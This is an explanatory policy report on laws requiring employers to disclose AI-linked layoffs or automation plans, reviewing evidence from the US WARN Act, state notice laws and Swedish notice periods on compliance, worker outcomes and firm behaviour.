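# Do mandatory disclosures of automation plans change how companies deploy AI?

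## What an automation disclosure rule asks of firms, and how it could change what they do

An automation disclosure rule legally requires employers to report when technology has replaced human work, or when they plan for it to do so. Three US states now have one in some form. New York began asking about AI in its layoff notices in 2025, Connecticut's requirement took effect in October 2026, and California passed a law in September 2026 that applies from July 2027. Under a bill in Congress, employers, including federal agencies, would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs linked to AI. Legislators are acting now because employers have started to name AI as a reason for cutting jobs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts attributed to AI so far in 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These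 states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Hardly anyone has evaluated whether rules of exactly this kind change how companies deploy AI or how their workers fare, so most of the evidence comes from older, related rules, such as those requiring layoff notice, notice of new technology to unions, and reporting on staff and pay.

### How the rules differ

The best-known of these related rules is the US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 (the WARN Act), which requires employers to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs and plant closings. The others differ from it in what triggers the duty to disclose, who receives the information, what the employer must disclose, and what happens after disclosure.

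| Kind of rule | Trigger | Recipient | Content | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff notice (WARN Act, state WARN laws) | A large layoff or closing | Workers, a state agency, local officials | Which jobs go and when; in some states, whether AI played a part | Time to look for work, and public help |
| Notice of technological change (Canada) | A planned change | The union | The change and the workers it affects | A chance to bargain |
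| Works council rights (Europe) | Planned new technology | An elected body of employees | The plan | Consultation |
| Human capital disclosure (US) | The annual report | Investors | A description of the workforce | Whatever investors make of it |
| Pay-gap reporting | A fixed date each year | The public | Differences in pay | Publicity |

For AI, the choice of what triggers disclosure probably matters most. A layoff has a date and a head count, so a court can tell whether the employer complied. But a firm that plans to have AI do work that people now do, which is called planned AI substitution, often needs no layoff. It can stop replacing the people who leave. To cover such cases, the July 2026 text of California's bill, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), included a separate notice for a "technological cessation in hiring". This is the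 permanent end of hiring for an occupation or position because of AI or other automation, even if some people still hold the job.

A duty to disclose plans takes effect earlier than one triggered by layoffs, but managers and unions can argue for a long time about when an idea became a plan. A fixed filing date avoids that argument. If every covered employer has to file each year, a missing report is a breach. If only layoffs trigger the duty, a missing report could mean that the employer had no layoffs to report or that it failed to comply.

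Who receives the disclosure determines what pressure the firm might feel, and whether it favors or discourages automation. Workers can look for other jobs, a union can bargain, and a regulator can inspect. Investors may well approve. In a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers cited by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 59 percent admitted emphasizing AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it "plays better with stakeholders". For a firm with that audience, reporting automation can be good publicity.

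Required disclosures range from a ticked box to a fairly full account. The California draft called for employers to report the number, occupation and location of the jobs lost to AI, the tasks the system would take over, the type of system, and the company that made or sold it. Whether an employer must report a job loss depends on the causation standard, the legal test of how far AI must have caused it. An earlier version of the bill covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by AI or other automation. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association opposed to the bill, objected that this was nearly impossible to prove, and the committee agreed that few if any layoffs have a single cause. The bill's author accepted a wider test, "in whole or in substantial part".

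Once an employer has filed its disclosure, the rules usually require very little else. The penalties are for failing to report, and an employer that reports on time may automate as it pleases. An earlier draft in California gave displaced workers at employers with more than 100 workers the right of first bid on other positions there, but the July text had dropped that right. The law firm Littler, in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, describes the signed law as adding disclosures without changing the existing coverage thresholds, notice period or penalties.

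### From a report to a changed plan

If the law doesn't charge firms for automating, any change in their conduct has to come from people who read the report. Fung, Graham and Weil give the standard account of how that could happen in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They compared eighteen disclosure policies, from nutrition labels to layoff notice, and checked eight closely against the research on each. They call the approach "targeted transparency", in which government compels an organization to publish particular facts for a particular purpose. Governments turn to it when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical (Weil, Graham and Fung, *Targeting Transparency*).

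Fung and colleagues call the path from report to result the action cycle. A firm reports, and someone who reads and understands the report responds by doing something different, such as quitting, bargaining or buying elsewhere. The firm then changes its practice, either because the response hurts it or because managers anticipated it. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades show the cycle working. Under a system the county adopted in 1997, restaurants post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, where diners see it when choosing where to eat. In the research that Fung and colleagues summarize, revenue rose 5.7 percent at A-grade restaurants and fell 1 percent at C-grade ones. Hospital stays for food-borne illness were down 13.1 percent in 1998.

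A workplace disclosure rule worked much less well. Since 1983, US employers have had to give workers data sheets on the hazardous chemicals they handle, but the cycle fails at every step. Only 51 percent of the sheets that researchers checked were even partially accurate in all their sections, and workers could understand about 60 percent of what the sheets contained. Workers who did understand the information made limited use of it, because changing jobs is daunting and persuading a manager to buy a different chemical is no easier. Managers had trouble telling whether anyone had turned down a job over chemicals or for another reason, so they had little reaction to respond to.

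Yet in one early survey, 30 percent of employers had switched to safer chemicals. Fung and colleagues think the sheets did more to inform the companies that buy chemicals, and perhaps to make them worry about lawsuits, than to help the workers they were meant for. They also point out that every documented case in which training and disclosure made a difference came from a unionized workplace, where somebody had the time and standing to interpret the sheets. More than 90 percent of private workplaces in the United States had no union.

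Workers have none of these problems understanding layoff notices, and they care a great deal about them. Fung and colleagues nonetheless rated the notices ineffective, largely because management decides on layoffs well before giving notice. They found few documented cases of an employer reversing the decision afterwards.

Mortgage lending offers a useful contrast. US banks must publish data on their home loans by race, gender and income. Hardly any borrowers look at the figures, but community groups do, and so do the regulators who decide whether a bank may merge with another. Banks tended to improve their lending to poorer communities before they applied for a merger. The readers who mattered controlled something the bank wanted. A union that can bargain over new technology has similar leverage, which an employee who has already received a layoff letter lacks.

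Firms can also change their behavior before anyone reacts to a disclosure. When US factories first had to publish their toxic emissions in the late 1980s, some large companies immediately promised cuts of up to 90 percent, and reported releases fell by more than half between 1988 and 1999. Some of that decline was real, but some companies had only changed how they estimated their releases, and others had switched to chemicals that were not necessarily safer. The decline also slowed after the first five years. Similarly, a manager worried about bad press over an automation plan might retrain people or slow the rollout, or might just describe the same plan in other words, and readers could not tell which from the filing alone.

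### Three outcomes to keep apart

An automation disclosure rule can succeed or fail at getting employers to disclose their plans, changing how they deploy AI, and helping workers and public agencies adapt. Each of these effects needs its own evidence.

Even if firms comply fully, a disclosure rule may not change how they deploy AI. Some supporters would still consider it worthwhile. California's sponsors mainly want data, arguing that the state needs to count job losses in order to plan for them.

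A disclosure rule may change how firms deploy AI without helping workers. Fung and colleagues distinguish a policy's effects, which are any changes in behavior, from its effectiveness, which is whether behavior changes as the policy intended. In their example, shoppers read the nutrition label, switch to a leaner cookie and then eat more cookies. An employer that avoids a layoff notice by leaving vacancies unfilled has also changed its behavior, but the jobs still disappear, more slowly and without a filing.

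Workers can also gain from disclosure when no employer changes its plans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, the law is meant to let workers look for other jobs or arrange retraining, and to let states and localities get services ready. Agencies can also use the notices to spot layoff trends early. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs finds in *WARNing* that the notices reveal these trends up to five months ahead of labor market reports, even though many companies file on the day of the layoff. Since the law is meant to help workers adjust to losing their jobs, the fact that employers rarely reverse a closure is a weak reason to call layoff notice "ineffective". A stronger reason is that, in the studies available when that verdict was reached, notice helped only some workers find new jobs, and only modestly.

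### How researchers isolate the effect of a rule

Employers that give long notice differ from those that give none. They may be larger, unionized, or in less of a hurry. Comparing the workers let go by each group would mix the effect of notice with the effects of those differences. Studies in this literature repeatedly use three methods to get around the problem.

Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Suppose, using invented figures, that one state adopts a notice law and its neighbor does not. The share of laid-off workers who spend time out of work falls from 40 to 33 percent in the state with the law, and from 40 to 38 percent in the neighboring state. The neighbor's 2-point fall is used as the estimate of what would have happened without the law, so the law's estimated effect is (33 − 40) − (38 − 40) = −5 points. This assumes that the share would otherwise have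 changed by the same amount in both states, which fails if legislators passed the law because they expected many closures. *Without a word of WARN-ing*, a Stanford thesis, uses differences in when US advance notice laws took effect, and associates notice with a reduction of five percentage points in joblessness immediately after job loss.

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a legal threshold. California's layoff statute, for example, covers establishments with 75 or more employees. Establishments with 74 and 76 employees should be much alike, except that only the larger one has to give notice, so the law probably caused any sudden jump in outcomes at the threshold. An age at which workers become entitled to longer notice can be used the same way. The method gives credible estimates for cases near the threshold but is little use for estimating the effect on a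 company with 10,000 staff. It also fails if employers deliberately stay at 74 employees.

Researchers can use instrumental variables when employers choose how much notice to give. They look for an outside factor that affects notice and influences the outcome only through notice. Suppose a labor office sends a reminder to a random half of employers. Of those reminded, 60 percent give notice, against 40 percent of the rest, and joblessness is 2 percentage points lower among the reminded employers' former workers. The reminder led only 20 percent of employers to give notice, so the estimated effect of notice itself is a reduction of 2 ÷ 0.20 = 10 points, which applies to the former workers of those employers. In practice, such outside factors are seldom random, and researchers usually disagree about whether they also affected workers in some other way.

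All three methods need a comparison group that the rule did not affect, or affected less. A nationwide rule that starts on the same day for everyone leaves few such groups, so researchers fall back on comparing before with after. The Cleveland Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, describes one such comparison, which used a survey of establishments from before the WARN Act and showed that lengthy notice (written notice at least about 30 days before job loss) became substantially more common under the act. Fung and colleagues, drawing on other studies, concluded that the act added only modestly to the notice employers already gave. Without an unaffected group, it is hard to tell which conclusion is right. State laws that go beyond the federal one are valuable to researchers because states without such laws can serve as a comparison.

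An AI rule brings two further difficulties. Nobody collects the figures it requires until it takes effect, so there is no baseline. Employers also know about the rule in advance, and those in California have nine months between its signing and its start date in which to bring a layoff forward.

Even a flawless study of an old layoff law would provide only indirect evidence about AI. Those laws cover job cuts that management has already decided on, whatever the reason, so researchers can use them to learn whether employers comply and whether extra weeks of notice help people find work, but not how a company behaves when it must disclose a plan it could still drop. The extra notice may also help less when AI causes the cuts. Someone who loses a job when a plant closes can often look for the same job at another plant. But State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, who wrote the California law, argues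 that AI can automate entire occupations almost overnight. If she is even partly right, starting a job search early helps less, because other employers are cutting the same job, and retraining matters more.

What employers must report is also hard to observe. Anyone can see that a factory has closed, but identifying the cause of a layoff takes judgment, and the people best placed to judge are the ones filing the form. Hospital error reporting may be the closer parallel. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) attributes its failure partly to the difficulty of telling a medical error from an ordinary bad outcome, which can take a long investigation and an expert's opinion. It also points to how few people are in the room when the error happens.

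## The US WARN Act and its state versions

The federal WARN Act, which took effect in February 1989, now appears to have meaningfully changed how much notice workers got, although early studies concluded that it barely did. But the act leaves out most layoffs, and many employers ignore it even where it applies.

### Which layoffs require notice

The working definitions are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989). An employer starts by counting its own staff. The act applies to businesses with at least 100 employees, leaving out anyone who averages fewer than 20 hours a week or has worked there for less than six of the past twelve months. (A business also qualifies if it has 100 employees including these part-timers and they work 4,000 hours a week between them.)

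Next, the employer counts the people who will lose their jobs at a single site within any 30-day period. Closing the site, or a distinct unit within it, requires notice if at least 50 people will lose their jobs. Layoffs without a closure require notice if they affect at least 500 people, or at least 50 who make up at least a third of the site's employees. An employer can therefore lay off many people at a large site without notice. *Dislocated Workers* (Morra, 1993), testimony from the GAO, the audit agency of Congress, describes a manufacturer that laid off 475 of its 1,700 workers and owed them no notice.

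The federal WARN Act's count of job losses excludes people who quit or retire, dismissals for cause, layoffs of six months or less, and contract staff on another company's payroll. An employer that brings in AI and cuts staff only through attrition therefore owes no notice under the federal act. A bank that drops an outside call center also owes no notice, although the company that employs the call center's workers might.

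For AI, the rule on closing a unit could matter more than the rule on mass layoffs. A unit can be a "specific work function", so an employer that dissolves a 60-person claims department in a building of 1,000 may owe notice even though 60 is far less than a third of the workforce. But the test is whether the unit's work has effectively ceased, and an employer could argue that it hasn't because software still does it.

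If the numbers reach the threshold, the employer must give 60 days' written notice to the workers or their union, to the state office that helps displaced workers, and to the chief elected official of the local government. It does not have to give notice when the job losses come from a strike or lockout, or from the end of a temporary project that the workers knew from the start was temporary. It may give shorter notice after a natural disaster, after a business shock it could not reasonably have foreseen, or while it is looking for money or customers that might keep a plant open. In those cases it must still give as much notice as it can and explain why the notice is short.

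No agency enforces the WARN Act. The Labor Department wrote the regulations but has no standing in court, so workers, their unions or local governments have to sue. An employer that loses owes each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits, and a local government can recover up to $500 a day for at most 60 days. Courts disagree on how to calculate the back pay. According to GAO's *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003), one federal appeals court counted calendar days, while the others that had ruled on it counted only the working days in that period, which reduces the maximum to about 42 days' pay.

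Morra knew of only 66 lawsuits by December 1992. Lawyers told GAO that workers balked at the cost of hiring an attorney, and some local officials worried that suing an employer would make their town look hostile to business. GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1993), the report behind the testimony, suggested that Congress make the Labor Department responsible for enforcement, but Congress never did.

Employers also have legal ways to skip the notice. Some pay workers for the notice period instead, and others offer severance in return for a signed waiver. The workers may lose no money, but the state office often learns of the layoffs too late to visit the workplace before they leave.

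### Splitting a layoff into batches

Suppose a company with 150 employees at one site wants to lay off 60 of them. That is more than 50 people and more than a third of the site's workforce, so the company must give notice if it lays them all off at once. If it lays them off in three rounds of 20, it might not have to, depending on the dates.

| When the 60 workers leave | Most job losses in any 90 days | Notice required? |
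|---|---|---|
| All on one day | 60 | Yes |
| 20 each on days 1, 40 and 80 | 60 | Yes, unless the employer proves separate causes |
| 20 each on days 1, 46 and 92 | 40 | No |

Congress anticipated the schedule in the middle row. Under the US Code's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification*, groups at the same site that are each too small to require notice count together if they lose their jobs within 90 days. The employer can avoid this only by showing that the losses resulted from "separate and distinct actions and causes" and were not an attempt at evasion. Before each round of layoffs, it therefore has to check for other job losses in the 90 days before and after. In a Louisiana case included in GAO's 2003 review of court cases, a federal appeals court combined two groups of hospital workers in this way and ruled for the workers.

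In the last row, no 90-day period contains more than two of the three rounds, so the total never reaches 50. If the company had given notice on day 1, all 60 people would have stayed on the payroll for another 60 days. On the split schedule they leave after about 46 days on average, so the company also saves on wages, though it has to announce layoffs three times.

The 90-day rule has another gap because it combines only groups of layoffs that each fall below the threshold. GAO gives the example of a company with 150 employees that lays off 20 people, then another 20, then 60, all within 90 days, where only the last 60 are entitled to notice.

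It is much less clear how often employers do this on purpose. Lawyers for both employers and workers told GAO that some companies manipulated the numbers or laid people off in waves to stay under the thresholds. The law firm Parker Poe says much the same in *WARN Act Does Not Prohibit Employers From Spacing Layoffs*, adding that some employers stagger layoffs because they don't yet know how many people they will have to cut. These are the impressions of lawyers who see disputes, and they don't include a count of how often it happens.

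Axios' *It's a rolling layoff world* (2025) reports the figure most suggestive of splitting. The jobs website Glassdoor analyzed WARN notices and found that layoffs of fewer than 50 people rose from 38 percent of the total in 2015 to 51 percent in 2025. That fits a shift toward smaller, repeated cuts, but it is weak evidence of evasion because when a company splits a layoff to avoid filing a notice, those cuts don't appear in the data. State laws that require notice of smaller layoffs could also have raised the share.

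A count of all layoffs by size and date would be better evidence, because it would show whether an unusual number stop at 49 people or resume just after the 90 days run out. None of the studies discussed here provides one. The thresholds give employers a reason to split layoffs, and practitioners say this happens, but nobody can reliably estimate how often.

### Whether the act produced more notice

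Most of the evidence on notice comes from the Displaced Worker Survey, in which the federal government asks people every two years whether they have lost a job. Since 1988 it has also asked whether they had written notice and how long it was. Addison and Blackburn (1994), in *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*, compared workers displaced in 1983–88, when notice was mostly voluntary, with those displaced in 1989–91. They found that the act had "at most a small impact" on notice of the required length, and attributed this at least partly to the thresholds. They also considered whether employers were ignorant of the law, defying it or arranging layoffs to avoid it, but found no strong evidence for any one explanation.

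GAO compared its 1990 data from employers with its survey from before the act, *Plant Closings*, in which about a third of establishments had given no notice before dismissing workers. The comparison showed a substantial rise in lengthy notice, but GAO was still dissatisfied with the result. In the 11 states it examined, the act did not cover 64 percent of layoffs that affected at least 50 people at workplaces of 100 or more. Among 149 closings that did appear to require notice, 54 percent of employers had filed none with the state. In a separate national sample of 397 notices, 29 percent gave workers less than the required 60 days.

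State offices received timely notice less often than workers did. About 54 percent of the sampled notices reached the offices less than 60 days before the layoff or closing, and 20 arrived after it.

*Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* (Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski, 2024) uses data through 2022 from the same survey as Addison and Blackburn, covering about 45,000 displaced workers. Its figures for 1986–91 closely match those Addison and Blackburn published three decades earlier. Their measurements were correct, but their data ended just before the share of displaced workers with lengthy notice rose from about 9 percent in 1990–91 to about 20 percent in 1992–93. The share stayed near that level for the next three decades.

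Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski have no definitive explanation for why notice took so long to increase, but they suspect that employers first had to learn about the law and then had to believe that somebody would enforce it. A third of the employers in GAO's 1993 report were unaware of the act's provisions or unclear about them. Few workers sued in the first two years, and lawsuits began to increase in 1991, shortly before notice did. An evaluation of a new AI disclosure rule after two or three years could make the same mistake as the early studies of WARN.

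The WARN Act probably caused most of the increase in advance notice of layoffs, though the evidence is good rather than conclusive. Notice rose in every region at about the same time, as it should under a federal law, but any other nationwide change would have had the same effect. The increase seems unlikely to have been a temporary effect of the early-1990s recession, because notice stayed high for decades afterward. The delay is harder to explain, since the law took effect in 1989 but its apparent effect began in 1992. Still, nobody has offered a convincing alternative explanation.

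GAO's second review, in 2003, found that about 24 percent of the 8,350 closings and mass layoffs in 2001 appeared to require notice. The rate was 82 percent for closings but only 13 percent for layoffs, largely because the one-third rule excluded layoffs affecting some 415,000 workers. Employers gave notice in 36 percent of the cases that appeared to require it, or 717 events, about 9 percent of all closings and mass layoffs that year.

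For closings alone, employers filed notice in 46 percent of the cases that required it, the same rate GAO found in its 11 states for 1990. Compliance on this measure should have improved if employers had needed a few years to learn the law. The two samples differ, and GAO's method may miss some notices because it matched companies by name and state. But notice doubled in the worker survey while employers' compliance didn't visibly change, which suggests that some of the extra notice came in layoffs the act doesn't cover. Employers filed 5,349 notices in 2001, far more than the 1,974 events that seemed to require one. The regulations encourage employers to give notice when in doubt, and many evidently do.

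GAO found some reasons for employers' reluctance to give notice, though the drawbacks were mostly small. In its 1993 survey of employers that had given notice, 61 percent put the cost of doing so below $500, 29 percent reported lower productivity afterward, and 47 percent thought their workers had found jobs sooner. Ten years later, GAO interviewed 23 employers, and 17 said some people had resigned after getting notice. Only two called this a hardship, and two had experienced sabotage. All of the employers in both studies had chosen to file, so GAO probably missed those most worried about giving notice.

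### What the states changed

By December 2025, fifteen states had their own versions of the WARN Act, and at least four had passed new or revised requirements that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Layoff Surge Spurs Fresh Push to Update Federal, State WARN Acts* (2025). Some recent changes add questions about AI. Older state laws mostly extend the notice requirement to smaller employers or layoffs, or require longer notice. The laws that seven states adopted between 2003 and 2019 varied in these ways at the time.

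| Law | Days of notice | Smallest employer covered | One-third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 60 | 100 employees | Yes |
| California | 60 | 75 | No |
| Illinois | 60 | 75 | Yes |
| Iowa | 30 | 25 | No |
| New Hampshire | 60 | 100 | Yes |
| New Jersey | 60 | 100 | Yes |
| New York | 90 | 50 | Yes |
| Vermont | 30 | 50 | No |

New York provides the clearest evidence that employers respond to the terms of a notice law. Its 90-day requirement took effect in February 2009. Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski found that the median notice filed there promptly rose from close to 60 days to close to 90 and stayed there. The median didn't change in Illinois, which kept its 60-day requirement. Employers that do file seem to aim for the legal minimum. A bill in Congress would require 90 days' notice nationwide and also send every notice to the US Secretary of Labor, according to Law and the Workplace's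 *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul of WARN* (2026).

The effect of covering more layoffs is harder to detect. Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski studied three large states that had extended notice requirements to more layoffs and found no convincing rise in the share of displaced workers who received lengthy notice. They point out that the extensions were modest and the margins of error for a single state are wide, so they could easily have missed an increase of a few percentage points.

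Malik and Rabier (2025), in *A Word of WARN-ing*, pooled all seven states in the table to look for such an increase. They used the same survey, with 17,086 workers displaced between 1993 and 2019. They compared the change in each state after its law took effect with the change in states that never adopted one, adjusting for worker characteristics such as occupation, job tenure and earnings. The laws raised the share of displaced workers with lengthy notice by 4.1 percentage points. The rise was 6.8 points in states where the law covered employers with fewer than 75 workers and 3.4 points in the other states, but both estimates are imprecise and the difference between them could be due to chance.

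This doesn't really contradict the Cleveland Fed economists, who examined one state at a time. The result is also fragile because it rests on only seven states. When Malik and Rabier estimated the effect separately for each year after adoption, the estimates varied and never exceeded about 2 points. A small increase is likely, but its size is uncertain.

Contrary to the usual complaint about enforcement, lengthy notice rose by about 8 points in states whose laws gave workers no right to sue, and by a small and statistically insignificant amount in states that gave them one. Malik and Rabier suspect that other features of the laws explain this. Iowa and Vermont, for instance, cover small employers and have no one-third rule. Those states may also have intended the government to enforce their laws. There are too few states to separate these explanations.

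### What the extra notice did for workers

After adjusting for workers' characteristics, Malik and Rabier found that those who got lengthy notice were 4.8 percentage points less likely to go through a spell without work than those who didn't. But employers may give more notice to people who would have found jobs quickly anyway. Workers with lengthy notice tended to have longer tenure and higher pay, and they may also have differed in ways the survey doesn't record.

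Malik and Rabier therefore used the state laws as an instrument for notice, assuming that the laws affected joblessness only through notice. This method divides the laws' effect on joblessness by their effect on notice, which was only 0.041, and so multiplies any error in the first effect by about 24. If an unrelated event lowered joblessness by one point in the adopting states, the estimate would show it as a 24-point benefit of notice.

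Economists call this a weak instrument. They measure its strength with an F-statistic, which by a common rule of thumb should be at least 10. Malik and Rabier's ranged from 1.5 to 7.4. The standard calculation implied that lengthy notice cuts joblessness by 72 to 79 percentage points, which would mean that about 30 of every 41 extra people who got notice avoided a spell without work because of it. Malik and Rabier reject these figures as implausibly large.

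Their preferred method, the local average response function, gives more weight to workers whose chance of getting notice seems to have depended on the law, and compares those who got lengthy notice with those who didn't. Using this method, they estimate the reduction at 5.3 points for any spell without work and 6.0 points for one lasting more than a week. They summarize the range as 4 to 7 points. Their estimates of the effects on earnings and the length of unemployment were too imprecise to support strong conclusions.

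The benefit appears largest for people with no education beyond high school. Lengthy notice lowered their chance of being out of work for more than a week by 9.2 percentage points, compared with a statistically insignificant 3.9 points for people with more education. That would make sense if better-educated workers hear about openings through contacts and need formal notice less. Malik and Rabier urge caution because the 9.2-point estimate is large and only just passes a loose test of statistical significance.

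The preferred method produces plausible numbers, but they call for further caution because it relies on the same seven laws and the same assumption that they affected joblessness only through notice. Its results are also close to those of the simple comparison that the instrument was meant to improve on. That could mean employers' choices about whom to notify hardly matter, or that the method hasn't removed their influence.

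Malik and Rabier describe the direct link between the laws and what happened to workers as small and inconsistent. They take this as a sign that the laws weren't affecting workers other than through the extra notice, but we would also expect this result if the extra notice did very little.

The findings have also changed between versions. An abstract of Malik's earlier work, in the American Economic Association's *The Effects of Advance Layoff Notice* (2024), reported that notice made women 7 percentage points more likely to find new work and had no effect for men. In the 2025 paper, the reduction in joblessness isn't statistically significant for either sex, and education matters most. A modest benefit still seems more likely than none, especially since Swedish research with a cleaner design also finds that longer notice shortens time out of work.

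If these estimates are right, a state law spares only two or three of every 1,000 displaced workers a period without a job. About 880 of the 1,000 would normally go through one. The law gets lengthy notice to about 41 more of the 1,000. If notice lowers each person's chance of joblessness by 4 to 7 percentage points, between 1.6 (41 × 0.04) and 2.9 (41 × 0.07) of them avoid it.

The shortfall arises mostly because few additional people get notice. If 1,000 people went from no notice to lengthy notice and the effect stayed the same, 40 to 70 of them would avoid a spell without work. The federal act seems to have given lengthy notice to about 110 more people per 1,000, so by the same arithmetic it would have helped four to eight of every 1,000 avoid one. Nobody has tested this estimate directly, and the effect may differ for workers in larger firms.

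WARN notices also give state agencies an early signal of job losses. Krolikowski and Lunsford (2024), in *Advance layoff notices and aggregate job loss*, found, as Revelio Labs did, that the number of workers named in the notices rises before unemployment claims do. This holds even though the notices cover only about 1.5 percent of private-sector layoffs and discharges, according to Fallick, Foote and colleagues (2024) in *Advance Layoff Notices and Worker Outcomes*.

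### Layoffs and technology

None of these studies measured whether the WARN Act reduced the number of layoffs or changed the technology that employers adopted. The Displaced Worker Survey results can't show whether it reduced layoffs. They describe only people who lost their jobs, so they omit any layoffs that employers called off because of the law.

Fallick, Foote and colleagues come closest to testing whether announced cuts go ahead. They matched WARN notices from Florida, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas to payroll records. They then compared the number of jobs an employer said it would cut with the largest fall in employment at that workplace over the next six months. In many cases the fall was much smaller than the announced cut.

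An employer's workforce may shrink by less than its notice announced even if workers and officials didn't use the notice period to talk it out of layoffs. An employer that is unsure how many people it will cut has good reason to name a high number, since it can owe 60 days' back pay to anyone it fails to warn. It may also have hired other people in the meantime, or made the cuts later. The preliminary work that Fallick, Foote and colleagues presented didn't separate these possibilities. They planned to compare workers on either side of the act's size thresholds, which would better test whether notice helps people find jobs but still wouldn't test whether it prevents layoffs.

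Two studies of innovation under WARN reach opposite conclusions. In *Labor Laws and Innovation*, Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2010) used the act's coverage cutoff to compare firms and found that covered firms innovated more, as measured by patents and patent citations. They suggest that employees take more risks on new ideas when a short-run failure is less likely to cost them their jobs. Guernsey, Kim and Lin (2023), cited by Fallick, Foote and colleagues, conclude that the act can make firms less flexible and so hold back innovation and growth. Patents record what a firm has invented, so they are weak evidence of whether it has bought machines or software to do its employees' work.

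In *Shielding firm value*, Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi (2022) examined other state employment laws, which made dismissing workers more expensive. Firms responded by developing more new production processes that cut costs, especially in industries where wages were a large share of spending. The firms best at innovating also increased their capital per worker more than others did. Sixty days' notice is a much lighter burden than many restrictions on dismissal, so the effect may not carry over. If it does, a notice requirement would give employers a small extra reason to automate.

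## Sweden's notice periods

In *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency*, Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2025) studied Swedish white-collar workers in their fifties who lost their jobs for all kinds of reasons. Their data were much better than those available to US researchers. Workers who qualified for longer notice spent less time out of work and moved to better-paid jobs. These gains seem to have slightly outweighed the lost output.

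### The jump at age 55

Swedish law requires one month's notice for workers with less than two years at a firm, rising to six months for those with ten years or more. Many collective agreements for white-collar workers in the private sector add six months for people over 55 with ten years' tenure. Neither the law nor these agreements require severance pay, but a worker can agree to take money in place of some of the notice, usually in a deal that the union negotiates.

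An employer planning to lay off at least five people at one plant within three months must first tell the public employment service how many jobs will go and why. It then negotiates with the unions over whom to lay off, under a last-in-first-out rule, and sends the agency a list showing each worker's name, when they got notice and when their job is due to end. These lists give researchers recorded dates, whereas US researchers mostly rely on what workers remember up to three years later.

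Cederlöf and colleagues studied 10,275 white-collar workers aged 52 to 58 who received notice between 2005 and 2016, using a regression discontinuity to compare those just under 55 with those just over it. No other rule they knew of changes at that age. The study's online appendix (2024) shows no sign of layoffs clustering just below the threshold, as they would if employers had picked people just under 55 to avoid longer notice periods. The two groups had also earned nearly the same for four years beforehand.

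Being over 55 added about 2.6 months of notice to a base of 6.7 months. The increase was well short of six months because many of the older workers lacked ten years' tenure and some of the younger ones had bargained for extra notice. The estimate drops to about 1.6 months if the analysis allows for a curved relationship between age and notice. Cederlöf and colleagues attribute the drop to wrongly recorded notice dates, which put some people on the wrong side of the age threshold. When they excluded everyone within three months of the threshold, the increase was 97 days, which supports the larger estimate.

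### Why firms keep quiet

The study uses a model to explain why a law might be needed. A firm and a worker agree on a wage for two periods, knowing that the job may become less productive in the second. The firm then privately learns that it will, and decides to lay the worker off. If the firm warned her at the start of the first period, she would look for another job while still on the payroll, and could look again later if that failed. She would also work less hard in the meantime.

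Let *y* be the worker's normal output, α the share of it that the firm loses once she has notice, and σ the amount by which notice improves her prospects, compared with starting to search only when unemployed. Notice raises total output if

σ > α*y*.

The firm bears the whole cost of giving notice, α*y*, and gets none of the benefit, σ. Without a law, it therefore gives no notice, even when the benefit would exceed the cost.

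Under a notice law, the firm has three options. It can give notice, which costs α*y*. It can pay the worker σ to leave without notice, since she won't accept less than the notice is worth to her. Or it can postpone the layoff and keep paying her for work that is no longer worth the wage.

In an invented example, a worker produces 100 and notice would reduce this by 30. If an early search is worth 50 to her, severance would cost the firm 50, so it gives notice and total output rises by 20. If an early search is worth only 10 to her, the firm pays her 10 to leave and avoids losing 30. Severance therefore lets firms avoid notice where it would be wasteful. Delaying a layoff still causes a loss, because by then the worker would be better off elsewhere. Across all workers, a longer notice period raises output if the value of early search minus the output lost to notice (σ − α*y), added up over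 those who get notice, exceeds the loss from delayed layoffs.

This works only if firms can afford severance. In the appendix, firms with plenty of liquid assets paid workers over 55 about an extra month's wages. Firms short of cash, nearly two-thirds of the total, paid them little or nothing extra. Some of those firms probably gave notice when a payment would have been better for both the firm and the worker.

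### What workers gained

Cederlöf and colleagues followed the workers for two years after they got notice.

| Outcome | Just under 55 | Change for those over 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the old employer | 7.9 months | +1.3 months |
| Time out of work | 6.8 months | −1.2 months |
| Moved straight to the new job (among those who found one) | 57% | +7.5 points |
| Wage in the new job, compared with the old one | −9.3% | +3.2 points |

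People given longer notice took just as long to find a new job, but they spent more of that time on their old employer's payroll. They earned an extra 1.6 months' pay, of which 59 percent came from less time out of work, 27 percent from severance and 14 percent from higher wages.

The wage gain came almost entirely from people who went straight from one job to the next. Two years after notice, the younger group had caught up by moving to better jobs. Both groups were by then earning about a quarter less per year than before the layoff, so longer notice reduced the losses in the first year or two but did not prevent lasting ones.

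The workers in the Swedish study already had more than six months' notice on average. Malik and Rabier, who estimated that notice reduced US joblessness by 4 to 7 percentage points, mostly studied people who would otherwise have had less than a month's notice. Both studies found that notice helps, but the Swedish figures provide little evidence of how much a first 60 days' notice helps.

### Notice or severance

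The over-55s also received about 17,000 kronor more in severance, roughly half a month's wage, so the jump at 55 combines the effects of notice and severance. To separate them, Cederlöf and colleagues used the ages of the other people in the same layoff, which affected a worker's severance but not their notice. Unions negotiate for everyone at once, and workers under 55 tended to get more severance when more of the coworkers losing their jobs were over 55. This allowed the researchers to estimate the effect of severance from coworkers' ages and the effect of notice from the worker's own age.

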